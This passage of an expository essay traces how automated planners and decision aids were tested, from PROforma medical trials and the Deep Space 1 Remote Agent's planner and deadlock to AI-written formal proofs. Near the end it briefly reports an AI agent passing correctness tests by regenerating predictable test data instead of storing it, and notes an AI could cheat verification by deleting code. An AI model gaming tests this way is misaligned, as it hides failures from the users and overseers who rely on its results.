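Potentially critical errors included failing to repeat a biopsy after an unclear result. Most of the other departures were minor, such as sending a low-risk patient to a geneticist. The design was stronger than LISA's because the specialists saw the same patient data on the same screens in both conditions, so the difference came from the advice and its explanations, not from replacing paper with a computer. But the scoring was similar to LISA's. A panel of four consultants had reviewed the program's knowledge and set the correct answers, and the program, using 125 arguments and facts, matched their answers for all 15 cases. The trial could therefore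 detect when a doctor rejected good advice but not when the program gave bad advice.

CAPSULE, the first practical PROforma application, helped family doctors prescribe by displaying a short list of drugs with the arguments for and against each. Walton, Gierl and colleagues tested it in *Evaluation of computer support for prescribing (CAPSULE) using simulated cases* (1997). They recruited 42 doctors from a random sample of 50 in Oxfordshire and compared three levels of computer support on 36 cases built from real consultations. Fox and colleagues reported an improvement of about 30 percent in the accuracy of decisions, as well as faster decisions and better use of resources.

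The company InferMed developed Retrogram for the drug maker Hoffmann-La Roche. The software interprets genetic test results to help doctors choose drugs for people with HIV. The multicentre HAVANA trial measured the amount of virus in patients' blood, which is much closer to a health benefit than anything measured in the studies on simulated cases. Fox and colleagues report that the genetic results alone helped doctors to lower the amount of virus, and that many more patients reached the target level when doctors also had Retrogram. They consider HAVANA the most definitive trial of a PROforma system, but give no figures. The title of the trial's own report mentions "HIV-1 genotyping and expert advice" and not software, so it is hard to tell from the summary by Fox and colleagues how much of the benefit came from Retrogram.

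Three smaller programs were also tested. In a study with simulated cases, RAGs helped family doctors draw more accurate family trees and assess inherited cancer risk. CADMIUM helped radiographers classify abnormalities on mammograms, with fewer missed cancers and false alarms. REACT helped geneticists plan care. Of the eight geneticists who tried it, seven had doubts at first, and seven strongly supported it after working through a scenario with actors.

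A later system called MATE supported meetings where surgeons, radiologists and other specialists decide together on a patient's treatment, rather than individual clinicians. Patkar, Acosta and colleagues studied its use by the breast cancer team at the Royal Free Hospital in London in *Using computerised decision support to improve compliance of cancer multidisciplinary meetings* (2012). MATE displayed recommendations alongside scans during the discussion. Fox and Khan report that the team used it routinely for about four years, with "very promising" improvements in how closely decisions followed the guidelines. Routine use is good evidence that busy doctors will accept such a program, but weaker evidence of a clinical benefit, because it comes from one hospital and the head of the breast team co-wrote the study.

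### Errors across 65 decisions

Fox's group was interested in whole courses of treatment because small error rates compound over many decisions. They counted about 65 points in breast cancer care at which a wrong decision could harm the patient or make the treatment less effective. If doctors get each decision wrong 1 percent of the time, and errors are independent, about 52 percent of patients (0.99^65) receive care with no errors. At an error rate of 5 percent, fewer than 4 percent do.

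The result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. The share of patients receiving error-free care could range from 35 percent, if no patient suffered more than one error, to 99 percent, if all the errors fell on the same 1 percent of patients. Real errors probably cluster, because some patients have complicated illnesses and some clinics are short of staff. The calculation also assumes that every patient goes through all 65 decisions and that every decision is equally error-prone.

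The 1 percent rate may be too low. In the triple-assessment trial, half of the journeys without advice contained a departure from the guidelines after only four decisions. Assuming independence again, that is about 16 percent per decision. However, the cases were deliberately more varied than a normal clinic's, and most of the departures were minor.

### Eight positive studies out of eight

Fox and colleagues calculated that if each study had been equally likely to turn out well or badly, the chance of eight good results would be 0.5^8, or 0.0039. This makes luck alone an unlikely explanation for the results, but other explanations are possible.

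Fox and colleagues' calculation gives each PROforma study a 50 percent chance of success, which is a low standard for computer advice in medicine. They cite a review in which 62 of 97 trials of decision-support systems, or 64 percent, found that clinicians performed better. At that rate, all eight PROforma studies would succeed about 2.8 percent of the time, seven times as often as in their calculation. PROforma's record looks more impressive against a different baseline. Fox, Glasspool and colleagues (2010), in *Delivering clinical decision support services*, sorted the trials in that review by type and found that only two of the seven systems that helped doctors to weigh options had shown significant clinical benefits, though seven is a small number.

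The studies were not independent of one another either, because members of Fox's group co-wrote the evaluations of six of the seven programs. Developers know which tasks suit their program, and they may be less eager to publish a disappointing result.

Most of the studies also used simulated cases, in which someone had already entered the patient's data and the doctor had agreed to use the program. These conditions may not hold in ordinary practice. *Ethical issues in implementation research* describes COGENT, a trial of a different decision-support system, which randomly assigned general practices in the north of England to use it for asthma or angina. The researchers found no significant effect on prescribing, other aspects of care or patients' quality of life, and doctors seldom used the system.

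The trials did not test whether PROforma's formal approach produced its successes, although Fox and his co-authors attributed them "in large part" to it. The trials mostly compared doctors who had a program's advice with doctors who had less advice or none, so an ordinary program with the same medical content might have done equally well. A fair test would give two teams the same guideline, have only one of them use PROforma, and compare the faults in the finished programs and the time each team needed to correct them. RAGs was compared with other software, and users preferred it 91.7 percent of the time, but that preference could reflect a better screen layout. CADMIUM and REACT are poor tests of the language because CADMIUM also relied on image processing, and the version of REACT in the trial used PROforma's ideas without representing the care plan explicitly.

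The results also apply only to programs that advise a doctor who can reject the advice. Fox and Khan warn that with little more than a "flick of a switch" a PROforma program can carry out its decisions without supervision, and they expect the potential savings to create pressure to allow this. They suggested that each program in the public library they were building might need its own safety case. For a program acting alone, the safety case would need to estimate how often the program is wrong about new patients. Neither the LISA trial nor the triple-assessment trial can provide this estimate, because both used the program's own recommendations as the correct answers.

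## Testing the planner that controlled the Deep Space 1 spacecraft

NASA's Remote Agent lacked a protection present in the PROforma trials, where a doctor could reject whatever the program recommended. It made its own plans on board a spacecraft and carried them out before anyone on Earth could review them. NASA launched the spacecraft, Deep Space 1, in October 1998 to test new technologies, including an ion engine, which produces weak thrust for long periods. The Remote Agent controlled it in two runs between 17 and 21 May 1999. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, describe this as the first time an artificially intelligent agent controlled a NASA spacecraft.

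Controllers normally send a spacecraft a detailed list of timed commands, which a large team prepares on the ground. The Remote Agent let operators send goals instead and worked out the commands itself. Its planner turned the goals into a schedule of activities, and its executive carried out the schedule by sending commands to the ordinary flight software. Another component, Livingstone, diagnosed faults by comparing sensor readings with a model of the hardware, and suggested repairs. A smaller program, the mission manager, stored the list of goals for the whole experiment, called the mission profile.

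### From a goal to a command

*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes how one goal in the mission profile, to spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's orbit, led to a scheduled task. The mission manager selected the goals for the coming period and passed them to the planner, along with the spacecraft's expected state at the start of that period. According to the planner's model of the spacecraft and its operating rules, working out the orbit required pictures of certain asteroids. The planner got the list of asteroids from the navigation software and scheduled a task called "MICAS take OPNAV images", MICAS being the camera.

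Each task added further rules. *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998) gives the full rule for taking a picture, which required the spacecraft to point steadily at the target throughout, the camera to be healthy and ready, and enough electric power to be available. If the spacecraft was pointing elsewhere, the planner had to add a turn, and it queried the attitude-control software for the turn's duration. When two activities conflicted, the planner backtracked, returning to its most recent choice and trying another. The planner took 50 to 90 minutes to produce a plan.

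The executive then broke the task into individual camera commands and checked that the camera stayed on. If the sensors showed the camera had not switched on, Livingstone worked out the most likely fault and suggested a repair, such as repeating the command. If no repair worked, the executive abandoned the plan, put the spacecraft into a safe standby state and requested a new plan that allowed for the broken camera.

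### Why the planner was hard to test

The planner could fail by producing an incorrect plan or by producing no plan in the time allowed. Smith and colleagues call the second a failure to converge. It is impossible to rule out, because some problems will always have solutions that the search cannot find in time. A single command from the ground or the flight software could shut the Remote Agent down, which gave some protection against both kinds of failure, but a bad sequence of commands can do serious damage before anyone reacts. Feather and Smith, in *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles*, cite the solar observatory SOHO, which lost contact with Earth in June 1998, apparently after errors in its preprogrammed commands.

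The testers described the planner's inputs with 20 parameters, such as the start time, the direction the spacecraft was pointing and the length of its turns. Some could take an unlimited number of values. Even after the testers limited each parameter to between two and ten values, about 31 billion combinations remained, although operating rules excluded some of them.

Smith and colleagues also knew of no test coverage measure designed for planners and had no time to develop one. Counting the lines of code that the tests ran would have revealed little, because the planner's search program was general and the knowledge about Deep Space 1 was in the model. A test could run most of the search program while using only a few of the model's rules.

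Judging the results was difficult too. As with the morphine pump's doses, there was no single right answer to compare a plan with, and checking a plan by hand against hundreds of rules was slow. Ideally, the testers would have proved that the model allowed only plans that met the requirements. Smith and colleagues thought such a proof might be possible for some requirements, but that the general problem was almost certainly undecidable, meaning that no algorithm could settle every case.

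### An automatic oracle for plans

The team therefore built a test oracle that could check any plan. They wrote a small set of requirements in English, which spacecraft engineers reviewed for completeness and accuracy. The team also expressed these requirements in first-order predicate logic, a notation for stating precisely what is true of everything of some kind, or of at least one such thing. For each test, a program loaded the finished plan into a database and evaluated every formula as a query.

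The oracle also checked each plan against the planner's own model, which contained more than 200 constraints. A program translated these into queries, so the team could regenerate the checks whenever the model changed. These checks could reveal a fault in the search program, but only the engineers' separate requirements could reveal a mistake in the model, because checks generated from the model would contain the same mistake.

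Feather and Smith give an example from the model. Whenever the ion engine's schedule contains an idle period, a period of thrust must follow it without a gap. In logic, this is

∀x (Idle(x) → ∃y (Thrust(y) ∧ Meets(x, y)))

or "for every idle period x, there is a thrust period y such that x ends exactly when y begins." Suppose a plan leaves the engine idle from 10:00 to 12:00 and starts the next thrust at 12:05. The oracle finds no suitable y for that idle period and reports the error. A plan with no idle periods satisfies the formula trivially, so the oracle listed such cases separately. Otherwise, a tester might have counted a plan as evidence about a rule that it never used.

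The oracle also helped with errors that could arise when rules were translated into the planner's language. That language was limited, so the people writing the model sometimes had to split one simple rule into several. Because the database language was more flexible, Smith could often write the original rule as a single query and check that the plans obeyed it.

An oracle can itself be wrong, and its most dangerous error is passing a bad plan. Feather tested for this by planting mistakes in good plans. Each plan also included a record of the constraints behind its activities, which the oracle compared with its own findings.

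Checking a typical plan took about two minutes. Checking is much easier than planning because the checker examines one finished schedule, while the planner searches through a huge number of possible ones. Researchers still use this difference. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), language models wrote plans that were not guaranteed to be valid, and an automatic validator called VAL checked every one so that the researchers could discard the failures.

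The weak point of the Deep Space 1 oracle was its list of requirements. If the engineers had overlooked a requirement, or if a formula differed slightly in meaning from its English version, the oracle would have passed bad plans. Smith and colleagues wrote that methods for dealing with this problem were still needed.

### All-pairs and all-values testing

The testers chose their cases in two ways. In all-pairs testing, every value of each parameter appears together with every value of each other parameter in at least one test. A small example uses three of the planner's parameters with three values each: the direction in which the spacecraft is pointing at the start, the engine's thrust level, and the length of a turn. Testing every combination would take 27 tests, but nine are enough to cover all the pairs. Each cell in this table is one test, and the number in it is the length of the turn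 in seconds:

| Starting direction | Thrust level 6 | Thrust level 12 | Thrust level 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 30 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Asteroid | 300 | 1,200 | 30 |
| Thrust direction | 1,200 | 30 | 300 |

All-values testing starts from a baseline case that is known to produce a valid plan and changes one parameter at a time. If parameter i has vᵢ values, the baseline uses one of them and each of the others needs its own test, so the total is 1 + Σ(vᵢ − 1). In the example, this comes to 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 tests. With a baseline of Earth, level 12 and 300 seconds, one test changes only the direction to "asteroid" and another changes only the turn duration to 1,200 seconds.

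If the planner fails whenever a turn takes 1,200 seconds, both methods find the fault. If it fails only when the spacecraft starts out pointing at an asteroid and the turn takes 1,200 seconds, the all-values tests miss the fault because they never change two parameters together. The all-pairs test in the middle cell of the table finds it. If the fault also requires thrust level 6, neither method finds it.

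The number of all-pairs tests grows slowly, in proportion to (v/2) log₂ k for k parameters with v values each. Doubling the parameters from 40 to 80 adds only as many tests as doubling them from 20 to 40, so a few hundred tests can cover a system with more than 80 parameters. The all-values formula gives 54 tests for the 20 parameters of the Deep Space 1 planner. The actual test set was larger because operating rules prohibited some combinations, and the testers generated a separate set for each of three groups of permitted inputs.

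The testers added the all-values tests to make failures easier to explain. A failed all-pairs test differs from the baseline in many ways, any of which could be the cause, while a failed all-values test differs in only one. When an all-pairs test failed, the testers first assumed that the failure had the same cause as that of a failed all-values test that shared a value with it. They investigated further only if the all-pairs test still failed after the developers fixed that bug.

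### 289 cases in six weeks

The test team needed about six work-weeks to run and analyse 289 cases, though running them took only about half a day of a tester's time. Three weeks went into updating and debugging the test cases and tools, mostly because the developers kept changing the model and the planner's interfaces, sometimes without telling the testers. Another week and a half went into reviewing the results, because the oracle detected when a plan broke a requirement but didn't identify the cause. Failures to converge were the hardest to diagnose, because there was no plan to examine and the testers had to read a record of the search.

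Smith and colleagues counted the bugs that each kind of test found:

| Type of bug | All-values tests | Further bugs found by all-pairs tests | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 |
| Interface with other software | 25 | 3 | 24 |
| Search program | 22 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 |

The last column includes special tests of the interfaces and bugs that people found by chance during development. All-pairs testing added only about a quarter to the number of bugs found by all-values testing, but it was much more useful for failures to converge, where it found 12 of the 32 bugs that the two methods detected. Smith and colleagues suggest that these failures often occur when several rules interact, and that changing one value at a time is less likely to trigger such interactions.

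Together, the two methods found 88 percent of the known bugs in the first two rows and about half of those in the next two. The true percentages are probably lower, because the totals exclude bugs that nobody found.

### A new mission profile in March 1999

To keep the number of tests manageable, the team had concentrated on variations of two mission profiles, one lasting 12 hours and the other six days. In March 1999 the managers of Deep Space 1 told the team not to switch off the camera, because of concerns about its temperature, and to limit the engine to about 12 hours of thrust so that the spacecraft would stay on course for an asteroid in July. The team replaced the six-day profile with a two-day one.

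The new profile had fewer goals than the six-day profile, but it left hardly any spare time between activities. In the six-day profile, the planner could usually fit an extra activity into a gap. With the new profile, it had to backtrack more and sometimes ran out of time before finding a plan. Smith and colleagues write in one passage that the new profile exposed no new bugs, and in another that it led to new cases where the planner failed to converge. Both statements can be true if a correct but too slow search does not count as a bug, but the spacecraft would still have been left without a plan.

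In *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues count 22 requests for changes to the planner in 1999, after the main test programme. Most were made because the planner could not find a plan in time. One cause was the compressed schedule. Another was the testers' assumption that the spacecraft's turns would take at most 20 minutes, when they could take over an hour. A third was a problem that all-pairs testing cannot reliably find, because it arose only from particular combinations of three values: the time needed to start the engine, the time until the next navigation pictures, and the length of the turn to the first asteroid.

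It was too late to rebuild the tests around the new profile, so the team adjusted the profile to avoid the known trouble spots and tested the variation that worried them most, the time at which the planner would have to start a new plan. A fault could force it to do so at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two days. The team used their knowledge of the model to identify 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change, then ran 88 tests at, near and between those moments and found two more bugs. They also calculated that the planner would fail to find a plan for about 0.5 percent of start times, or about 14 minutes' worth, and prepared procedures for continuing the experiment if that happened. They ran no comparable tests on other variations of the new profile.

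The team did not fix every bug they found. A review board rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes to the Remote Agent. It became stricter as the flight approached, because any change could introduce new faults and there was little time to repeat the tests. Instead of fixing a bug, the team could fly with it and choose a scenario that would not trigger it.

### What the flight could show

The planner showed no faults in flight, although a concurrency error in the executive ended the first run early. The planner's search for the first plan alarmed the team because it followed a different path from the one they had seen on the ground. The spacecraft's file of asteroid targets differed from the one on the ground computer, so the planner was solving a new problem. It still produced a correct plan. Nayak and colleagues reasonably consider this evidence of robustness, but the team had also failed to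 notice before the flight that they were testing with the wrong file.

A few days of operation could show little about the planner's reliability. It had to produce only a few plans, and even ten correct plans in a row would be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as about one in four. The 289 test cases don't provide a failure rate either, because the testers chose them to expose faults rather than to randomly sample the situations the planner would meet in flight. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that they had "no objective measure of the delivered reliability".

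NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars has since provided a much longer record of onboard planning. The test campaign for the rover's planner began in October 2021, two years before the planner went into regular use, according to JPL (2025), the NASA laboratory that operates the rover. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the planner had operated for more than 400 plans over more than 700 Martian days.

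For planners without such a record, Smith and colleagues proposed several ways to measure coverage. One was to count how many of the model's constraints the tests had exercised, and in how many different ways. The oracle already listed the constraints that each plan used. Another was to analyse which goals compete and test each kind of conflict. If two types of goal use electric power, for example, one test would overload the supply with goals of the first type, a second with goals of the other type, and a third with a mixture.

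The team also estimated what it would have taken to test a much wider range of mission profiles. Describing any profile with up to three goals of each type would take 140 parameters. With three values for each parameter, all-pairs testing would need 175 cases, fewer than the team ran. But the testers would have needed software to generate the profiles and remove those with impossible goals, to avoid wasting time on failures that no planner could have prevented. Identifying every impossible set of goals is at least as hard as planning, though simple checks could catch many of them.

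## Model checking the Deep Space 1 executive, and the deadlock in flight

The concurrency error that cut short the Remote Agent's first run was in the executive, the component that carried out the planner's schedules. The executive ran many tasks at once, such as keeping the camera on while turning the spacecraft, and the computer switched between them every few steps. A concurrency error does harm only when the steps of different tasks happen to run in a particular order.

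Testers can choose a program's inputs, but they usually can't control the order in which its concurrent tasks' steps run. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such tasks in about 5.6 trillion. Small differences, such as what else the computer is running, can change the order, so a test may pass a thousand times and then fail with the same inputs.

NASA's Mars Pathfinder had this problem in July 1997, when its computer kept resetting and losing scientific data. Lowry explains in *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions* that an urgent process was waiting for a low-priority weather process to finish. If a communications process started running then, it could keep the urgent process waiting so long that a safety timer restarted the computer. Engineers later judged that tests based only on inputs and outputs could not have found the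 error.

In April and May 1997, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center used the SPIN model checker to look for concurrency errors in the Remote Agent's executive. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes that work and a second analysis after the flight.

### How SPIN searches for errors

SPIN checks a model of a program, which an engineer writes in a language called PROMELA. Holzmann, SPIN's author, explains in *Using SPIN* that the model is a set of processes that run at the same time and exchange messages or share variables.

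SPIN treats each process as a finite automaton, which is a set of states and the steps that lead from one to another. A process's state consists of the point it has reached in its code and the values of its variables. The system's state combines the states of all the processes with the shared variables and any messages in transit. Any process that can take a step may go next, so one system state can lead to several others. The state space is the set of all states the system can reach.

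The search is practical because many different runs pass through the same states. If two ten-step tasks share no data, the system has only 121 combinations of positions (11 × 11), even though the steps can interleave in 184,756 ways. SPIN follows one run as far as it can. When it reaches a state it has already visited, it returns to the most recent state with an untried step and continues from there. If two steps don't affect each other, SPIN can often try them in one order and skip the other, which is called partial-order reduction.

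The simplest property to check is an assertion, a condition that must hold whenever a process reaches a certain line of code. Engineers express properties of whole runs as formulas in temporal logic. SPIN negates the formula and builds an automaton that accepts only runs that break the property. It then moves this automaton in step with the model. If the automaton accepts none of the model's runs, the property holds for the model. Otherwise, SPIN prints the steps of a run that breaks it.

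A single state can't violate a property containing "eventually", because the awaited event might still happen later. Only a run that goes on forever without the event violates it. In a finite state space, an endless run must revisit a state, so SPIN searches for a reachable loop in which the event never happens.

### Two properties of the executive

Many of the executive's tasks depended on some condition staying true, such as the camera being on. Before bringing about a condition, a task had to lock it in a shared table so that no other task could undo it, for example by switching the camera off. A database recorded which conditions were actually true on the spacecraft. A background process called a daemon woke up whenever the table or the database changed, and compared the two. If the table showed that a task had locked "camera on" and achieved it, but the database showed the camera off,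 the daemon had to interrupt the tasks that relied on that condition.

The Ames group checked two properties:

- A task releases all its locks before it ends.
- If a locked condition breaks, every task that relies on it eventually stops, either by itself or because the daemon interrupts it.

For the locks, they put an assertion at the end of each task. They wrote the other property as

G (condition_broken → F tasks_informed)

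or "always, if a condition breaks, then eventually the tasks that rely on it have been informed."

The relevant part of the executive was about 3,000 lines of LISP, which the group reduced by hand to a 500-line PROMELA model. The model kept the operations on the lock table and left out most other details. The group also limited the number of tasks and conditions to keep the state space small. The modelling took about 12 person-weeks over six calendar weeks. Verification took about one more week, very little of it computing time. SPIN typically explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states, which took at most 20 seconds and 7 megabytes of memory.

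The group found five errors. Four were concurrency errors. One of these broke the property about locks, and the other three broke the property about informing tasks. The fifth error only wasted time by running some code twice.

The lock error occurred if a condition broke just as a task was about to release its lock on it. The daemon interrupted the task, which then ended with the lock still in the table. The programmers had made sure that an interrupted task would still release its locks, but they had not protected the release itself from interruption.

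The Remote Agent's programmers said the analysis found errors that they would probably have missed otherwise and exposed a major design flaw.

### A missed wake-up, step by step

One of the three errors in informing tasks later proved the most important. The daemon slept when it had nothing to do, and a signal woke it when something changed. Changes could also happen while the daemon was awake, so the executive kept a count of them. Before going back to sleep, the daemon compared the current count with the one it had last recorded. If they differed, it ran its checks again.

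Suppose that both counts stand at 7 and the camera is on, as one of the tasks requires. SPIN found a run like this:

1. The daemon compares the lock table with the database and finds no inconsistency.
2. It compares the two counts. Both are 7, so nothing has changed, and its next step will be to go to sleep.
3. Before it takes that step, the camera switches off unexpectedly. The count rises to 8 and the executive sends the wake-up signal, which has no effect because the daemon is still awake.
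4. The daemon goes to sleep.

The daemon has missed the change, and the task continues as if the camera were on. Any later change would wake the daemon, which would then detect the problem. In a busy system this might happen almost at once, so the error could go unnoticed in many tests. SPIN found it because it checks that the property holds in every run, including runs in which nothing else ever changes.

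The Ames group suggested having the daemon compare the counts and go to sleep within a critical section, a stretch of code during which the computer does not switch to another task. The camera's failure could then come only before the comparison, in which case the counts would differ, or after the daemon had gone to sleep, in which case the signal would wake it.

### The deadlock

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999, at about 11 a.m. Pacific time. At around 7 the next morning, the team noticed that the agent had not stopped the ion engine when it should have. The executive had blocked, but the spacecraft and the rest of the Remote Agent were healthy.

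The cause was another missing critical section, this time in code that carried out plans. Two of the executive's threads, or concurrent tasks, took turns, each waiting for a signal from the other, doing its work and sending a signal back. Like the daemon, each thread compared two counts to check for a new signal before going to sleep. In flight, a signal arrived after one thread had made this check but before it went to sleep, and the signal was lost. Both threads then slept, each waiting for the other's signal.

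This situation is called a deadlock. It was more damaging than the daemon's missed wake-up because no later event could correct it. Each thread could be woken only by a process that was also asleep.

More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not revealed the error, and Bernard and colleagues write that the threads had raced each other thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock. But if failures arrive at a constant rate, 300 hours without one shows, at 95 percent confidence, only that the rate is below about one per 100 hours. At that rate, the chance of a failure within 20 hours is about 18 percent. The calculation also assumes that the timing in flight matched the timing on the ground, which it may not have.

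### Recovery without a patch

The executive could still accept simple commands, so the team used them to collect information before stopping the experiment. By then the Remote Agent had met about 70 percent of its objectives. By late Tuesday afternoon the team had found the missing critical section and written a patch. Overnight, in about ten hours, they designed a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining objectives and tested it with the patch on the ground.

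On Wednesday the managers of Deep Space 1 accepted the new scenario but refused to send the patch to the spacecraft. They thought the patch had not been tested enough, and the ground tests suggested that another deadlock within six hours was very unlikely. The team prepared a procedure for meeting most of the objectives even if the deadlock recurred. On Friday the Remote Agent ran the scenario without a deadlock and met the rest of its objectives.

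The estimated chance of a second deadlock depends on which running hours are counted. One failure in 320 hours on the ground and in flight suggests a chance of about 2 percent over six hours, while one failure in the 20 hours of flight alone suggests about 26 percent. A single event is too little evidence to choose between these figures. The managers' decision was sensible even at the higher figure, because a deadlock had already proved harmless to the spacecraft, a single command could switch the Remote Agent off, and nobody had comparable experience with the patched program.

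### Finding the error again in a weekend

The Ames group offered to help when they heard about the failure. On Friday the Remote Agent team gave them the executive's source code without saying where the error was, and challenged them to see how long formal methods would take to find it. The group gave themselves until Monday, when the people who knew the answer would be back from mission control.

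They split into two teams. One read the code, picked out about 700 suspicious lines and gave them to the other team on Saturday afternoon without saying what looked wrong. The second team spent most of its time working out what the lines did, then wrote a small model of them in Java. On Sunday morning its model checker reported the deadlock that had happened in flight.

The second team used Java PathFinder, which the Ames group had developed after the 1997 analysis because translating LISP into PROMELA had taken so long. It automatically translated Java programs into PROMELA for SPIN to check. SPIN checks for deadlocks by default, so the team didn't need to write a property. They still had to translate the executive from LISP into Java by hand. Simplifying and translating the code took about two hours, compared with 12 person-weeks for the much larger model in 1997.

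The experiment was not completely blind, because the group already knew that the failure involved an exchange of signals between two processes, and members of both teams recognised the pattern from the daemon. The result is good evidence that a model checker can quickly confirm or reject a suspicion about a few hundred lines of code, but much weaker evidence that the group could have found an unfamiliar error somewhere in the whole executive over a weekend.

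### The gap between the model and the program

The group had found this type of error in 1997 and suggested a remedy, but the same mistake still reached the spacecraft. Havelund and colleagues give two reasons. They set out in 1997 to evaluate model checking, and had neither the task nor the resources to verify the whole executive. The programmers also wrote the faulty code after the analysis had ended, so its results did not apply to that code. The Remote Agent's formal approval for flight relied on conventional testing.

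The group could have missed errors even in the part they checked, because they simplified the program informally and never proved that every error in the LISP code would also appear in the model. All the errors they found in the model were real, but leaving out details could have hidden others. For example, a model with three tasks cannot show an error that requires four tasks to interact.

Simplifying code for a model can also create errors that the original doesn't have. The event count in the original code could grow without limit, which would make the state space infinite, so the count in the Java model ran 0, 1, 2 and then returned to 0. If exactly three signals arrived between two checks of the count, it would appear unchanged, and a thread in the model could go to sleep when the real one would have detected the signals.

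The group later built a tool that made this simplification more safely. The simplified program stored only the answers to yes-or-no questions about the counts, such as "does the thread's recorded count equal the current count?" For each step of the original program, an automatic prover worked out how the answers could change. Where the prover couldn't tell, the simplified program allowed both answers. This technique, called predicate abstraction, keeps every possible behaviour of the original program. It may also add others, and if the engineer chooses unhelpful questions, the model is too vague to prove anything.

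Havelund and colleagues concluded that checking a design is not enough, because code always contains more detail than its design and any detail can contribute to a failure. They wanted tools that would let programmers check source code during development. At the time, the main obstacle was the labour of making a model small enough to search.

### AI-written models and proofs

By 2026, AI could do much of that labour with little human effort. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who leads the programming tool Claude Code at Anthropic, asked a language model to describe another of the company's programs in formal languages and look for mistakes. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs, including race conditions, the kind of timing error that stopped the Remote Agent. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company,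 consider this an excellent way to find bugs. They add that it doesn't yet show that the remaining code is correct, since a proof covers only the model and the specification, and in a run like this the AI writes both.

Proofs now take less work too. The proof of seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years, ten times as long as building it. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a smaller proof, about a model of a payment rule in blockchain software. It took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025, and the company estimated a year later that AI agents would cut this to less than one.

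The largest project so far is OSS-Verify, by Anthropic and the verification company Theorem. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026) in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. Nobody has to read them, because a small, separate program checks every step. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the project works and what it leaves out.

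OSS-Verify avoids the hand-made model that took the Ames group most of its time. Claude proves properties of the compiled machine code, so no simplification of the source code can hide an error. If Claude finds a bug, it changes the library and proves the corrected version. An AI could cheat by deleting any code that might crash, so the developers penalise changes and audit them. The project found hundreds of bugs.

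But the proofs cover only programs with a single thread. The error on Deep Space 1 could occur only with two threads, so OSS-Verify in its current form could not have found it. For programs like the executive, engineers still need a method that handles thread interleavings, such as model checking.

### Choosing what to prove

OSS-Verify also saves the work of writing specifications. Many open-source projects already have fuzz harnesses, short test programs that feed a library random data to see whether it crashes. OSS-Verify turns each harness into a theorem that for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the test program finishes normally, without memory errors or failed assertions. This is a far stronger guarantee than running the test on a few billion random inputs, but it covers only the way that test program uses the library.

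Lim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small invented library that reads data from a stream. Its harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it, and a proof shows that this sequence never crashes. Suppose a program instead opens a 64-byte stream, reads 40 bytes and then asks for 40 more. The library should reduce the second request to the 24 bytes that remain, but it compares the request with the full length of 64, allows it and reads 16 bytes past the end of the data. The proof is correct, but it covers only a single read, so it misses a bug that any ordinary user could trigger.

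Real harnesses for 29 of the libraries used an average of only 22.1 percent of the functions available to other programs. Lim and colleagues had AI agents write broader harnesses that call the functions in any permitted order, and coverage rose to 89.3 percent. The agents took the rules about order from each library's code and documentation and wrote them in temporal logic. One such rule is that a program may read a stream only while it is open. The researchers then checked the harnesses by hand.

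They have not yet proved the libraries correct under these broader conditions, and have released the harnesses as a challenge to others. The proofs will be harder because the sequence of calls can be any length. A prover has to find a fact that stays true after every call, such as "the reading position is never beyond the end of the data", and prove that each function preserves it.

An experiment by Anthropic supports their view that deciding what to prove is now the harder part. Researchers gave a language model old versions of programs containing 21 known bugs and asked it to find them by reasoning informally about whether the code was correct. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), the model found eight bugs when it had to work out for itself which rules the code should obey, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the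 rule that each bug broke. The second task is much easier because the rule points towards the bug, but the difference still gives some idea of how much a good specification helps.

### Assumptions about the environment

Even a proof of the right property depends on how the program's surroundings behave. The OSS-Verify proofs assume that formal descriptions of the processor and the Linux operating system are accurate. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of zlib, a data-compression library, with random inputs. The tests exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the verified program relied on to run.

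The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its guidance software relied on an assumption that was true for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5. The software, reused from Ariane 4, converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5's horizontal velocity was much greater, so the value did not fit. The backup system failed in the same way, and the rocket destroyed itself shortly afterwards. An engineer could have proved that the value would always fit on Ariane 4's trajectory, but that proof would not have applied to Ariane 5.

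*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the assumed and the real environment the model gap. It distinguishes this from the requirement gap, the difference between what people want and what the written requirements specify. In one example, an AI agent had to speed up a program that stores data. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the agent's version regenerated the values instead of storing them. It ran about six times as fast and passed every correctness test. The requirements did not state that the program must keep whatever data its users supply, and the test data did not resemble real data. An experienced programmer would probably have rejected this solution without a written rule.

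Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify that the model gap is closed for a system in an open, changing world. A more detailed description of the world is still a model, and a proof based on that model cannot show that it includes everything relevant. They allow exceptions for tightly bounded problems. For example, an engineer can state exactly what an 8-bit adder must output for each of its 65,536 pairs of inputs, although even then the proof would not cover overheating.

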